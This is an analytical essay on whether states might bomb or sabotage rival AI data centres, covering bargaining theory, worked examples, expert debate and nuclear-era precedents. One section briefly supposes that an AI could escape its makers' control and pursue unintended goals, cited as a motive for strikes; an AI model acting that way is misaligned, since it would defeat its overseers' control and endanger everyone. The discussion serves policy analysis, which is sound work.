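# Preventive strikes on AI data centres and the risk of great-power war over transformative AI

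## What a strike on an AI project would be, and why states might consider one

A preventive strike on an AI project is one state's attack on another's data centres, or on something they depend on, to keep the other state from gaining overwhelming power through artificial intelligence. No government has openly carried one out. Analysts worry that one could happen between two nuclear-armed states whose companies both build advanced AI.

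A strike might come about after one of the two states pulls ahead in AI. Its AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems (an automated AI research loop), and each generation arrives sooner than the last. The other state learns of this from satellite pictures, spies and the companies' announcements. Its leaders conclude that within a year or two the rival could have weapons and an economy that would make their own forces, perhaps even their nuclear forces, useless. Neither state has threatened the other yet, but these leaders now think their position will never again be as good as it is today.

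States that are behind a rival could wait, in the hope that the technology disappoints or that they can copy it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. They could also ask the rival to slow down or share what it has, but such bargaining faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. The rival can promise today not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it has that strength. Finally, they could sabotage the project covertly to buy time, or bomb it.

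Writers often use "strike" for both sabotage and bombing, which differ greatly in how the target government can respond. A government that finds corrupted software in its computers may not know who put it there, or may prefer to keep quiet about it, but it has to respond publicly if its buildings are bombed.

### The terms

Transformative AI means AI, of any kind, able to change economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash of the American policy institute RAND, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. For Rendall and colleagues, AGI must match the most competent humans. A few scholars think AGI already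 exists. The difference in definitions could matter because two governments could disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow AGI quickly, because an AI as good as the best human researchers could work on its own successors, which could then work on theirs. This process is commonly called an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics doubt it will happen. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved considerably earlier.

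A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist its holder. Most of the argument for attacking depends on this idea, which is also the most doubtful of the terms. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not bring dominance by itself, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence.

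Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips, often in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, usually on many thousands of chips.

### Preventive or preemptive

People who discuss bombing data centres often call it preemption, though they usually mean prevention. A preemptive strike hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack, as Israel struck the Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai in 1967. A preventive strike targets a more distant danger. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, no Iraqi attack was imminent, and Israel acted against a weapon that Iraq might one day have. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 blurred the distinction, and ordinary usage still does.

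Training a large model does not mean that a state is about to attack anyone, so a strike on the project would be preventive rather than preemptive. This affects how likely a strike is. Leaders preempt when they believe that war is coming whatever they do and that they can choose only who strikes first. In a preventive strike, they give up the peace they could have today because of a forecast, so they need to be very confident in it, and they will have trouble defending it to anyone else.

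If leaders had good evidence that the rival meant to use a new AI system for a disarming attack as soon as it was ready, bombing the project just before the system was finished would come close to preemption. The rival's lead in AI would not be enough on its own to make a strike close to preemptive.

### The target and the two states

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large computing sites, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, less than 10 km apart as a rule of thumb, that share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. The biggest can draw as much power as a city. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, leads the November 2026 ranking with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, compared with San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.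 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that about 80 per cent of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few sites could easily be wrong.

Frontier AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. They also cannot move, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that an adversary can locate and measure a capability at a known address.

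Like a reactor or a missile factory, a data centre is a single expensive site, but destroying it would not necessarily end the programme. A finished model is a set of files, which its owner can copy to another site. A data centre may also run many jobs at once for many users, so a picture of the building does not show whether a dangerous training run is going on inside.

Most discussions take the United States and China as the two states. They lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and they already face a possible war over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. The United States has more computing power. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are there, even though it applies a lower size threshold elsewhere to balance its coverage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Chinese site with about 170 megawatts of power, about a sixth of New Carlisle's,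 and some 81,000 H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. China's shortage of computing power starts with chip production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

These figures give China more reason to fear being left behind and the United States more reason to fear a surprise. It is less clear whether Beijing sees a race at all. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a tool (Chan 2026). Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Talk of a race is much more common in the United States, where a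 congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American AI company, warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

Leaders who do not think AGI would be decisive have little reason to bomb a rival that is close to building it, so Chinese scepticism, while it lasts, lowers the risk of a Chinese strike. But American officials and companies keep saying in public that whoever wins the race to AGI will gain a great deal, and Chinese leaders may come to believe them.

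### Three motives for an attack

A state might attack because it fears domination. Rendall and colleagues report worries that advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Fearon may well be right, but leaders can still start a war over an unfounded fear. Fear of domination might also lead the state that reaches AGI first to attack in order to keep its monopoly. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* rates such an attack as relatively more likely than one to prevent a monopoly, but puts the probability of war low in absolute terms.

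A state might instead fear that an AI will escape its makers' control and harm everyone, in which case it hardly matters whose AI it is. A government that really acted on this fear would also have to stop its own project or explain why it was safe. It would also have something to offer the other side, because both face the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

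A government can fear both that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate it and that the rival will lose control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states in either case. But the two fears call for different reassurance. Proof that a project is safe would not reassure a government that fears domination, since a rival could dominate it with a system that obeys every order, and an offer to share the benefits would not reassure one that expects the system to kill everyone. A government that attacked out of rivalry would also have every reason to say it had acted for humanity's safety, and the victim would be unlikely to believe it.

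Finally, a state already at war may hit data centres because they are valuable enemy infrastructure, like ports or power stations. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which Help Net Security recounts, are an example. They are evidence that states will treat data centres as military targets, but poor evidence that any state is ready to start a war over AGI, because Iran was already at war.

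### From a moratorium to security studies

The best-known early proposal to bomb a data centre came from fear of losing control of AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay in TIME on 29 March he wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time, and for tracking every GPU (the type of chip used for AI) sold. If a country outside the agreement built a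 large cluster anyway, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The press reaction was fierce. Vice, for example, ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Two days after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He meant a conventional strike, made even if the target state had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. That is a fair reading of the essay, but the headline also had some basis, because he asked governments to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

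In later notes, he conceded that treaties normally bind only those who sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary, citing Osirak as a precedent. (He used "preemptively" in the loose sense.) He argued that the allies should announce well in advance what they would bomb, because the worst case is that a builder expects them to back down and they do not. He observed that this would hold even if the danger from the data centre were not real, because once nuclear-armed governments believe in the danger, others have to take that belief into account.

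Security scholars began studying the subject in earnest in 2025. Yudkowsky's strike would enforce a ban that the attackers also obey, whereas the newer literature mostly concerns two rivals that each have an AI project and are under no ban. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a deterrence regime based on the threat of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Burdette and Demelash asked what would make leaders choose preventive war. In September, RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, whose contributors consider, among other questions, whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. By August 2026, CNAS was advising American policymakers to use a scenario exercise to rehearse the circumstances in which they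 might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI.

Many people in the field think the bombing scenario is far-fetched. A RAND author doubts, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would at least keep them from going to war over it. But they also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND work on preventive attack that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

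Judging the risk therefore starts with how much the leaders of the weaker state, or of a leading state about to lose its monopoly, think they would lose by waiting, and with what governments did when they had similar fears about a rival's new weapon. The next question is whether leaders could tell in time to act that a particular project had become dangerous. The risk also depends on whether an attack would stop the project or only delay it, and for how long. It depends too on what the victim would do in return and whether other states would regard the attack as lawful. The answers affect the choice between threatening sabotage in advance, making attack less tempting through restraint and sturdier systems, and agreeing on limits that each side can check.

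## Working out when an attack would look worthwhile

Leaders considering an attack on a rival's AI project have to compare what they would gain by attacking now with what they would keep if they waited. Political scientists make this comparison using the bargaining theory of war. James Fearon developed its best-known version, and thirty years later he wrote about whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent.

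In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight. War kills people and destroys property, so it leaves two states with less to share of whatever they are fighting over. Both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division they expect the war to produce. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, for instance, could take about 80 per cent of what is at stake by agreement, and both sides would avoid the losses of war. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fight.

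One reason two governments may fail to reach a peaceful settlement is private information. Each knows more about its own weapons and resolve than its opponent does, and has a motive to exaggerate both. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other side's hackers had already got into its systems. Two governments might then go to war, each expecting to win.

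The other reason is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so war can break out even between governments that know everything about each other. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in preemptive attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Computing power is also a source of power over later disputes. If Washington agreed to a demand from Beijing to halt a training run, it would give up part of the strength it needed to refuse the next demand. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops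 it.

### A worked example

A numerical example of the model shows how large a shift in power has to be before it causes a war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, with 0.1 of that value in the present and 0.9 in the future. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and the winner would keep everything for good. The declining state would lose 0.1 through the fighting itself, so attacking today is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it.

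If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole of the present, worth 0.1. In the future, the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is whatever a war would then be worth to the declining state. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning slips to 0.45. A later war would be worth 0.35 to it, and multiplying by the future's weight of 0.9 gives 0.315. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.415, slightly more than attacking, so peace holds.

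Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1. A later war would be worth nothing to it, so the rising state would not need to offer it anything. Waiting is worth at most 0.10 and attacking is still worth 0.40, so the declining state attacks.

| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
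| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Attack |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

The war in the middle row is a waste for both states. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, each state expects 0.40 from a war, and the war destroys the remaining 0.20. The rising state would willingly promise its rival 0.45 to avoid that, but both know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once the balance has shifted.

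In the bottom row, war is costlier. At a cost of 0.45, attacking is worth only 0.05, so the declining state prefers to wait even though it will end up with very little. With a fall to 0.1, it would prefer to attack only if the cost of war were below 0.4. An all-out war between nuclear powers would presumably cost far more than that, which is the best reason to think neither the United States nor China would start one over AI.

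The speed of the shift also matters. The same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 need not cause a war if it is spread over six periods, each worth a tenth of everything still to come. The declining state's chance could fall to 0.44, then 0.37, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12 and finally 0.10. At each step, the rising state could make up for the loss with an immediate concession. If the whole fall happens at once, the rising state has nothing big enough to offer.

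The model makes strong assumptions: both governments know the odds and the costs, both care only about the average outcome, and war is total and final. It also assumes that power will shift whatever the two states agree, so they cannot negotiate to slow the shift, although proposals to limit AI would do that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would remove the source of the problem.

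The rising state also holds all the bargaining power, because it makes an offer that the declining state can only accept or fight over. In that case, the declining state would attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.43. If it could instead claim everything above what the rising state would get from a war, the threshold would drop to about 0.23. A state that expects to keep some leverage, for example over chip supplies or trade, can therefore tolerate a much bigger loss of military power before it attacks.

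In this model, the danger comes from the declining state, because a rising state does best by keeping the peace while it grows. However, Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war. A country that is gaining on its rival overall could therefore still be the one to attack.

### From all-out war to a limited strike

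Most analysts who worry about data centres have something smaller than all-out war in mind. Leaders would bomb or sabotage one project and hope that the fighting stopped there. A simple inequality adapts the reasoning to that case, as an illustration with invented numbers rather than a tested model. Leaders strike if

q × s × L > e × W + k

where

- q is the chance that the rival's project, left alone, would give it dominance;
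- s is the chance that the strike would prevent this;
- L is the loss to the attacker if the rival did become dominant;
- e is the added chance of a major war because of the strike;
- W is the loss from that war;
- k is the direct cost of the strike, such as lost aircraft or sanctions.

The left side is the harm that leaders can expect the strike to avert, and the right side is the harm they can expect it to cause them. Suppose they think domination would be as bad as a major war, and put both L and W at 100. They think the strike has an even chance of working (s = 0.5) and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a major war (e = 0.15). For simplicity, k is zero. If they put the chance that the project leads to dominance at 0.2, the strike averts an expected loss of 10 but adds an expected loss of 15, so they hold off. If they put that chance at 0.5, the strike averts an expected loss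 of 25 and still adds 15, so they strike.

The turning point is q = 0.3. Two advisers could agree on every military fact and still give opposite advice because one takes AI more seriously and so assigns a higher q. Their estimates of L matter as much. If the rival's dominance would mean a loss of 30 for the attacker rather than 100, the strike could avert a loss of at most 15, and it would not be worthwhile even if leaders were certain that the project would succeed. But some leaders may think domination is worse than war. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If L is 200, the turning point falls to q = 0.15.

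The inequality leaves out the option of waiting a few months to learn more. Leaders who are unsure about q may want to wait, unless they think they are about to lose the chance to strike. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the abstract of a study of how states might respond to losing the race, says that uncertainty about AGI might either make the pressure to attack especially strong or discourage leaders from running great risks over a danger whose size and date they do not know.

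### Which beliefs raise the odds

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash, is the most developed study of the question. It applies a framework of four variables to three scenarios. The newsletter Import AI quotes the main passages.

The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power, which covers both q and L in the inequality. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The worked example helps to explain why these last two beliefs matter. A rapid change leaves no time for a series of concessions, and a lasting lead means that the state that falls behind cannot expect to recover by waiting.

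The next variable, s in the inequality, is how effective the available strategies are. Bombing has to be better than milder measures, not just better than doing nothing. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts trying to outcompete the rival as preventive action, along with export controls, cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, war. If leaders in the example above could also choose a covert sabotage operation that works with a probability of only 0.3 but raises the chance of a major war by just 3 percentage points, then at q = 0.5 bombing would have a net value of 10 and sabotage a net value of 12. Leaders would prefer bombing only above q = 0.6. On these numbers, many governments alarmed enough to act would choose sabotage.

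Burdette and Demelash also consider what the attacker would lose by using each strategy, which corresponds to e, W and k. Between nuclear powers, nearly all of this loss comes from the risk that the victim retaliates and the conflict escalates.

Their remaining variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, either as a war or as extortionate demands from the rival once it is stronger. A government that trusts its rival sees little to prevent, but one that already expects a war over Taiwan may think that a strike mostly brings forward a war it would have to fight anyway. If the strike adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a major war instead of 15, the turning point falls from q = 0.3 to q = 0.1. General relations between Washington and Beijing could therefore affect the danger as much as any development in an AI laboratory.

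Burdette and Demelash think that war is unlikely because leaders would have to hold four beliefs at once before taking such a gamble. They would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, that force can prevent it, and that they can use force without setting off a general war. If leaders were as likely as not to hold each belief, all four would coincide only one time in sixteen if the beliefs were independent, but they are not, because someone frightened enough to accept that AGI will be decisive will probably also find it easier to think the worst of the rival.

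Burdette and Demelash base this estimate on judgement, since no state has faced a rival with AGI. Other writers are more worried, and Hendrycks and colleagues are near the opposite extreme. The finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one seems more reliable, because it fits the bargaining theory. A state with a monopoly is at its most powerful and expects to decline once others catch up. It may also have better means of attack than a state that is behind. On this view, the United States could be the attacker as easily as China.

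### Would the winner of the race dominate?

The size of L depends on what a lead in AI would let a state do. Karl Mueller of RAND lists four abilities that enthusiasts claim for the first state to reach AGI:

- military and cyber weapons against which other states cannot protect themselves;
- defences that make it invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack;
- economic growth so fast that it transforms the distribution of power;
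- control of information good enough to manipulate a rival's political system.

Fearon answers all of these in his essay in RAND's 2025 collection. He thinks that AGI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Cyberattacks on the enemy's command systems would usually have only a temporary effect.

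The target could also make the task harder by using decoys, moving at random and isolating its command systems more strictly from outside networks. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, nuclear powers could keep their missile submarines in lakes: Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Attackers could overwhelm it with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling in a bomb. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

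Fearon offers North Korea as a counterexample to the argument from economic dominance. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A state defending its own survival will accept a high risk. On control of information, he considers it fanciful that an AI could make a whole population believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead.

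This is a strong argument against the idea that the loser of the race would be helpless, because most of the countermeasures use technology that already exists. It is weaker on timing, because countermeasures depend on budgets and organisations, and Fearon accepts that a marginal improvement in one state's ability to strike first could set off a costly and dangerous arms race. Some of his remedies would themselves be alarming. A government that hid nuclear devices in its rival's cities, or programmed its missiles to need no further contact after launch, would keep its deterrent but increase the risk of accidental war.

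Fearon also allows for smaller losses. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, or help the United States and its partners stop such an attack. Losing Taiwan, or the ability to take it, would matter greatly to either government but would not threaten its existence. In such cases L is well below 100. If L is around 30, a strike that carries a 15 per cent risk of major war is not worthwhile at any value of q.

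Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon complains that nobody can usefully define something beyond human conception, but they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Fearon had anticipated part of this objection. He argues that if one can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make no sense, he adds, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

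The Gulf War of 1991 gives advocates of decisive advantage more concrete evidence, since the American-led coalition used superior technology to defeat a large Iraqi army. Negele and colleagues report that, according to critics, Iraq's isolation and its poor training, command and morale also contributed. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. After reviewing the literature, Negele and colleagues conclude that neither transformative growth nor a military upheaval is inevitable.

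Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to build a lead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. They write that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. If Fearon is right that AGI would not be decisive, the reason to attack is weaker, but so is the case for racing, by a wide margin.

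Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Fearon's argument therefore makes a strike less likely only to the extent that generals and politicians believe it, and the people who brief them on AI may not understand nuclear forces.

### Theft and slow adoption

A rival's lead is less frightening if it won't last, and spies could shorten it. Negele and colleagues warn that current security may not stop thieves from copying a model's files. For a state that is behind, theft is easier than attack, and bombing the rival's laboratories would destroy what its own spies hope to copy.

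But a stolen model is of limited use to a state without enough chips to run it on a large scale, and China is short of chips. If models were improving every few weeks, a copy would also go out of date quickly. Theft has the opposite effect on the state that is ahead, because if its leaders expect to lose their monopoly to spies within a year, they have a reason to use their advantage while they have it.

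Slow adoption would calm both sides. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and trained units, each of which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries. In that time, rivals could copy the technology, adapt to it or strike bargains, much as in the six-step version of the worked example.

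Many AI researchers expect faster progress. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite saw at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow it down. No one has experienced the situation these forecasts describe, but a defence ministry might still plan for rapid progress because failing to anticipate it would be more dangerous than failing to anticipate slower progress.

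### How much AI research AI already does

The fast scenarios depend on an automated AI research loop, so the best early evidence on speed comes from the AI companies. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

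Other evidence is less dramatic. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the agents' judgement lags behind their programming skill. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has also risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If automation were already greatly speeding up progress, the index should have started to rise faster.

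IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thinks that analysts understand much less well how far this would accelerate AI itself. A foreign government may be less careful. Intelligence services also read the figures that the companies publish for customers, investors and American officials, and a jump from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about six months is easy to extrapolate. A government that did so might put q well above what the evidence supports.

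### What Chinese leaders believe

Public evidence suggests that China's leaders do not currently see AGI as the prize in a race for dominance. They are aware of AGI, and Negele and colleagues cite the record of a Politburo discussion in April 2023, chaired by Xi Jinping, as a sign that China is considering it at the highest level. But state rhetoric is mostly about economic benefits. The government wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth $100 billion that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. This agrees with Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress.

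IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will scale to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expects to copy the technology and use it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. A government with either of these views would want good spies and gain little from a strike.

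Neither the United States nor China behaves quite as if everything depended on the outcome of the AI race. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that "US-associated actors" have constructed nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

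Governments' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their announcements, because a government that believed AGI would be decisive might well keep quiet about it. Chinese beliefs could also change. IAPS expects Beijing to follow American AI closely, and thinks American companies and agencies probably cannot keep their technical progress secret from it. In that case, Chinese leaders should learn fairly soon if the sceptics among them are wrong.

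It could be more dangerous for a government to start worrying about AGI late than early. Leaders who had worried about it for ten years would have had time to protect their nuclear forces and to bargain over each small loss of position. Leaders who dismissed the idea until an American system was visibly improving itself would face the whole loss at once, as in the version of the worked example that ends in an attack.

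## What states did when a rival neared a new weapon

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival that was close to building nuclear weapons. They had to judge how much worse off they would be once the rival had the weapons, whether they knew where all the sites were, and how the rival would respond to an attack. Several seriously considered attacking but held back. No government has yet had to make this decision about a rival close to AGI, but it would face many of the same questions.

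### Governments that waited

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. They feared that a Soviet bomb would expose American cities to attack and let Stalin threaten Western Europe more freely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm and trusted ally.

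American leaders knew little about how far the Soviet programme had got. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The United States also had fewer bombs than most people assumed, probably only about a dozen in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. Truman never came close to ordering one. In 1950 the strategy paper NSC 68 considered preventive war and rejected it, partly as morally repugnant and partly because bombing would probably not make Moscow surrender.

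The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in these years that while the American monopoly lasted, the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should threaten war if it refused. He later denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had been prepared to see the threat carried out, although he had expected Stalin to give way. Yudkowsky's proposal for a moratorium enforced by airstrikes resembles Russell's in that force backs up a rule that is supposed to bind everyone, and both plans work best if nobody has to use it.

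The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States expected a hostile dictatorship to end its monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, but did not attack to keep it. This is only one case, and the United States had so few bombs that its leaders could not have been confident of winning quickly.

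By the early 1960s the United States was worried about China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered force, and that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In 1963 Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might help, but Khrushchev was not interested.

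Officials disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. A State Department study concluded that it would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, and that an attack might miss important sites and would at best delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. American analysts had satellite pictures of the test site, but they expected a plutonium bomb and doubted that China would hold a test before the end of the year. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. Kennedy had considered bombing China, but eight years after the test President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations.

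After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities. China already had nuclear weapons, but its arsenal was small and it had few means of delivering it. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike, and the Nixon administration made it known that it opposed one. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September, and the crisis eased.

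In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants after inspectors found irregularities there. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The two governments instead reached the Agreed Framework, which held for some years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected toll of military action.

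In all three cases where the United States held back, the rival eventually got the bomb. None of the three has used it in war, but leaders at the time could not have known they wouldn't. A few decades without disaster also do not show that the risk was small.

### Osirak and al Kibar

Israel has twice bombed another country's reactor without warning. It first attacked Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and there would have been "another Holocaust". Iran had already tried to destroy the reactor in September 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, but did only minor damage.

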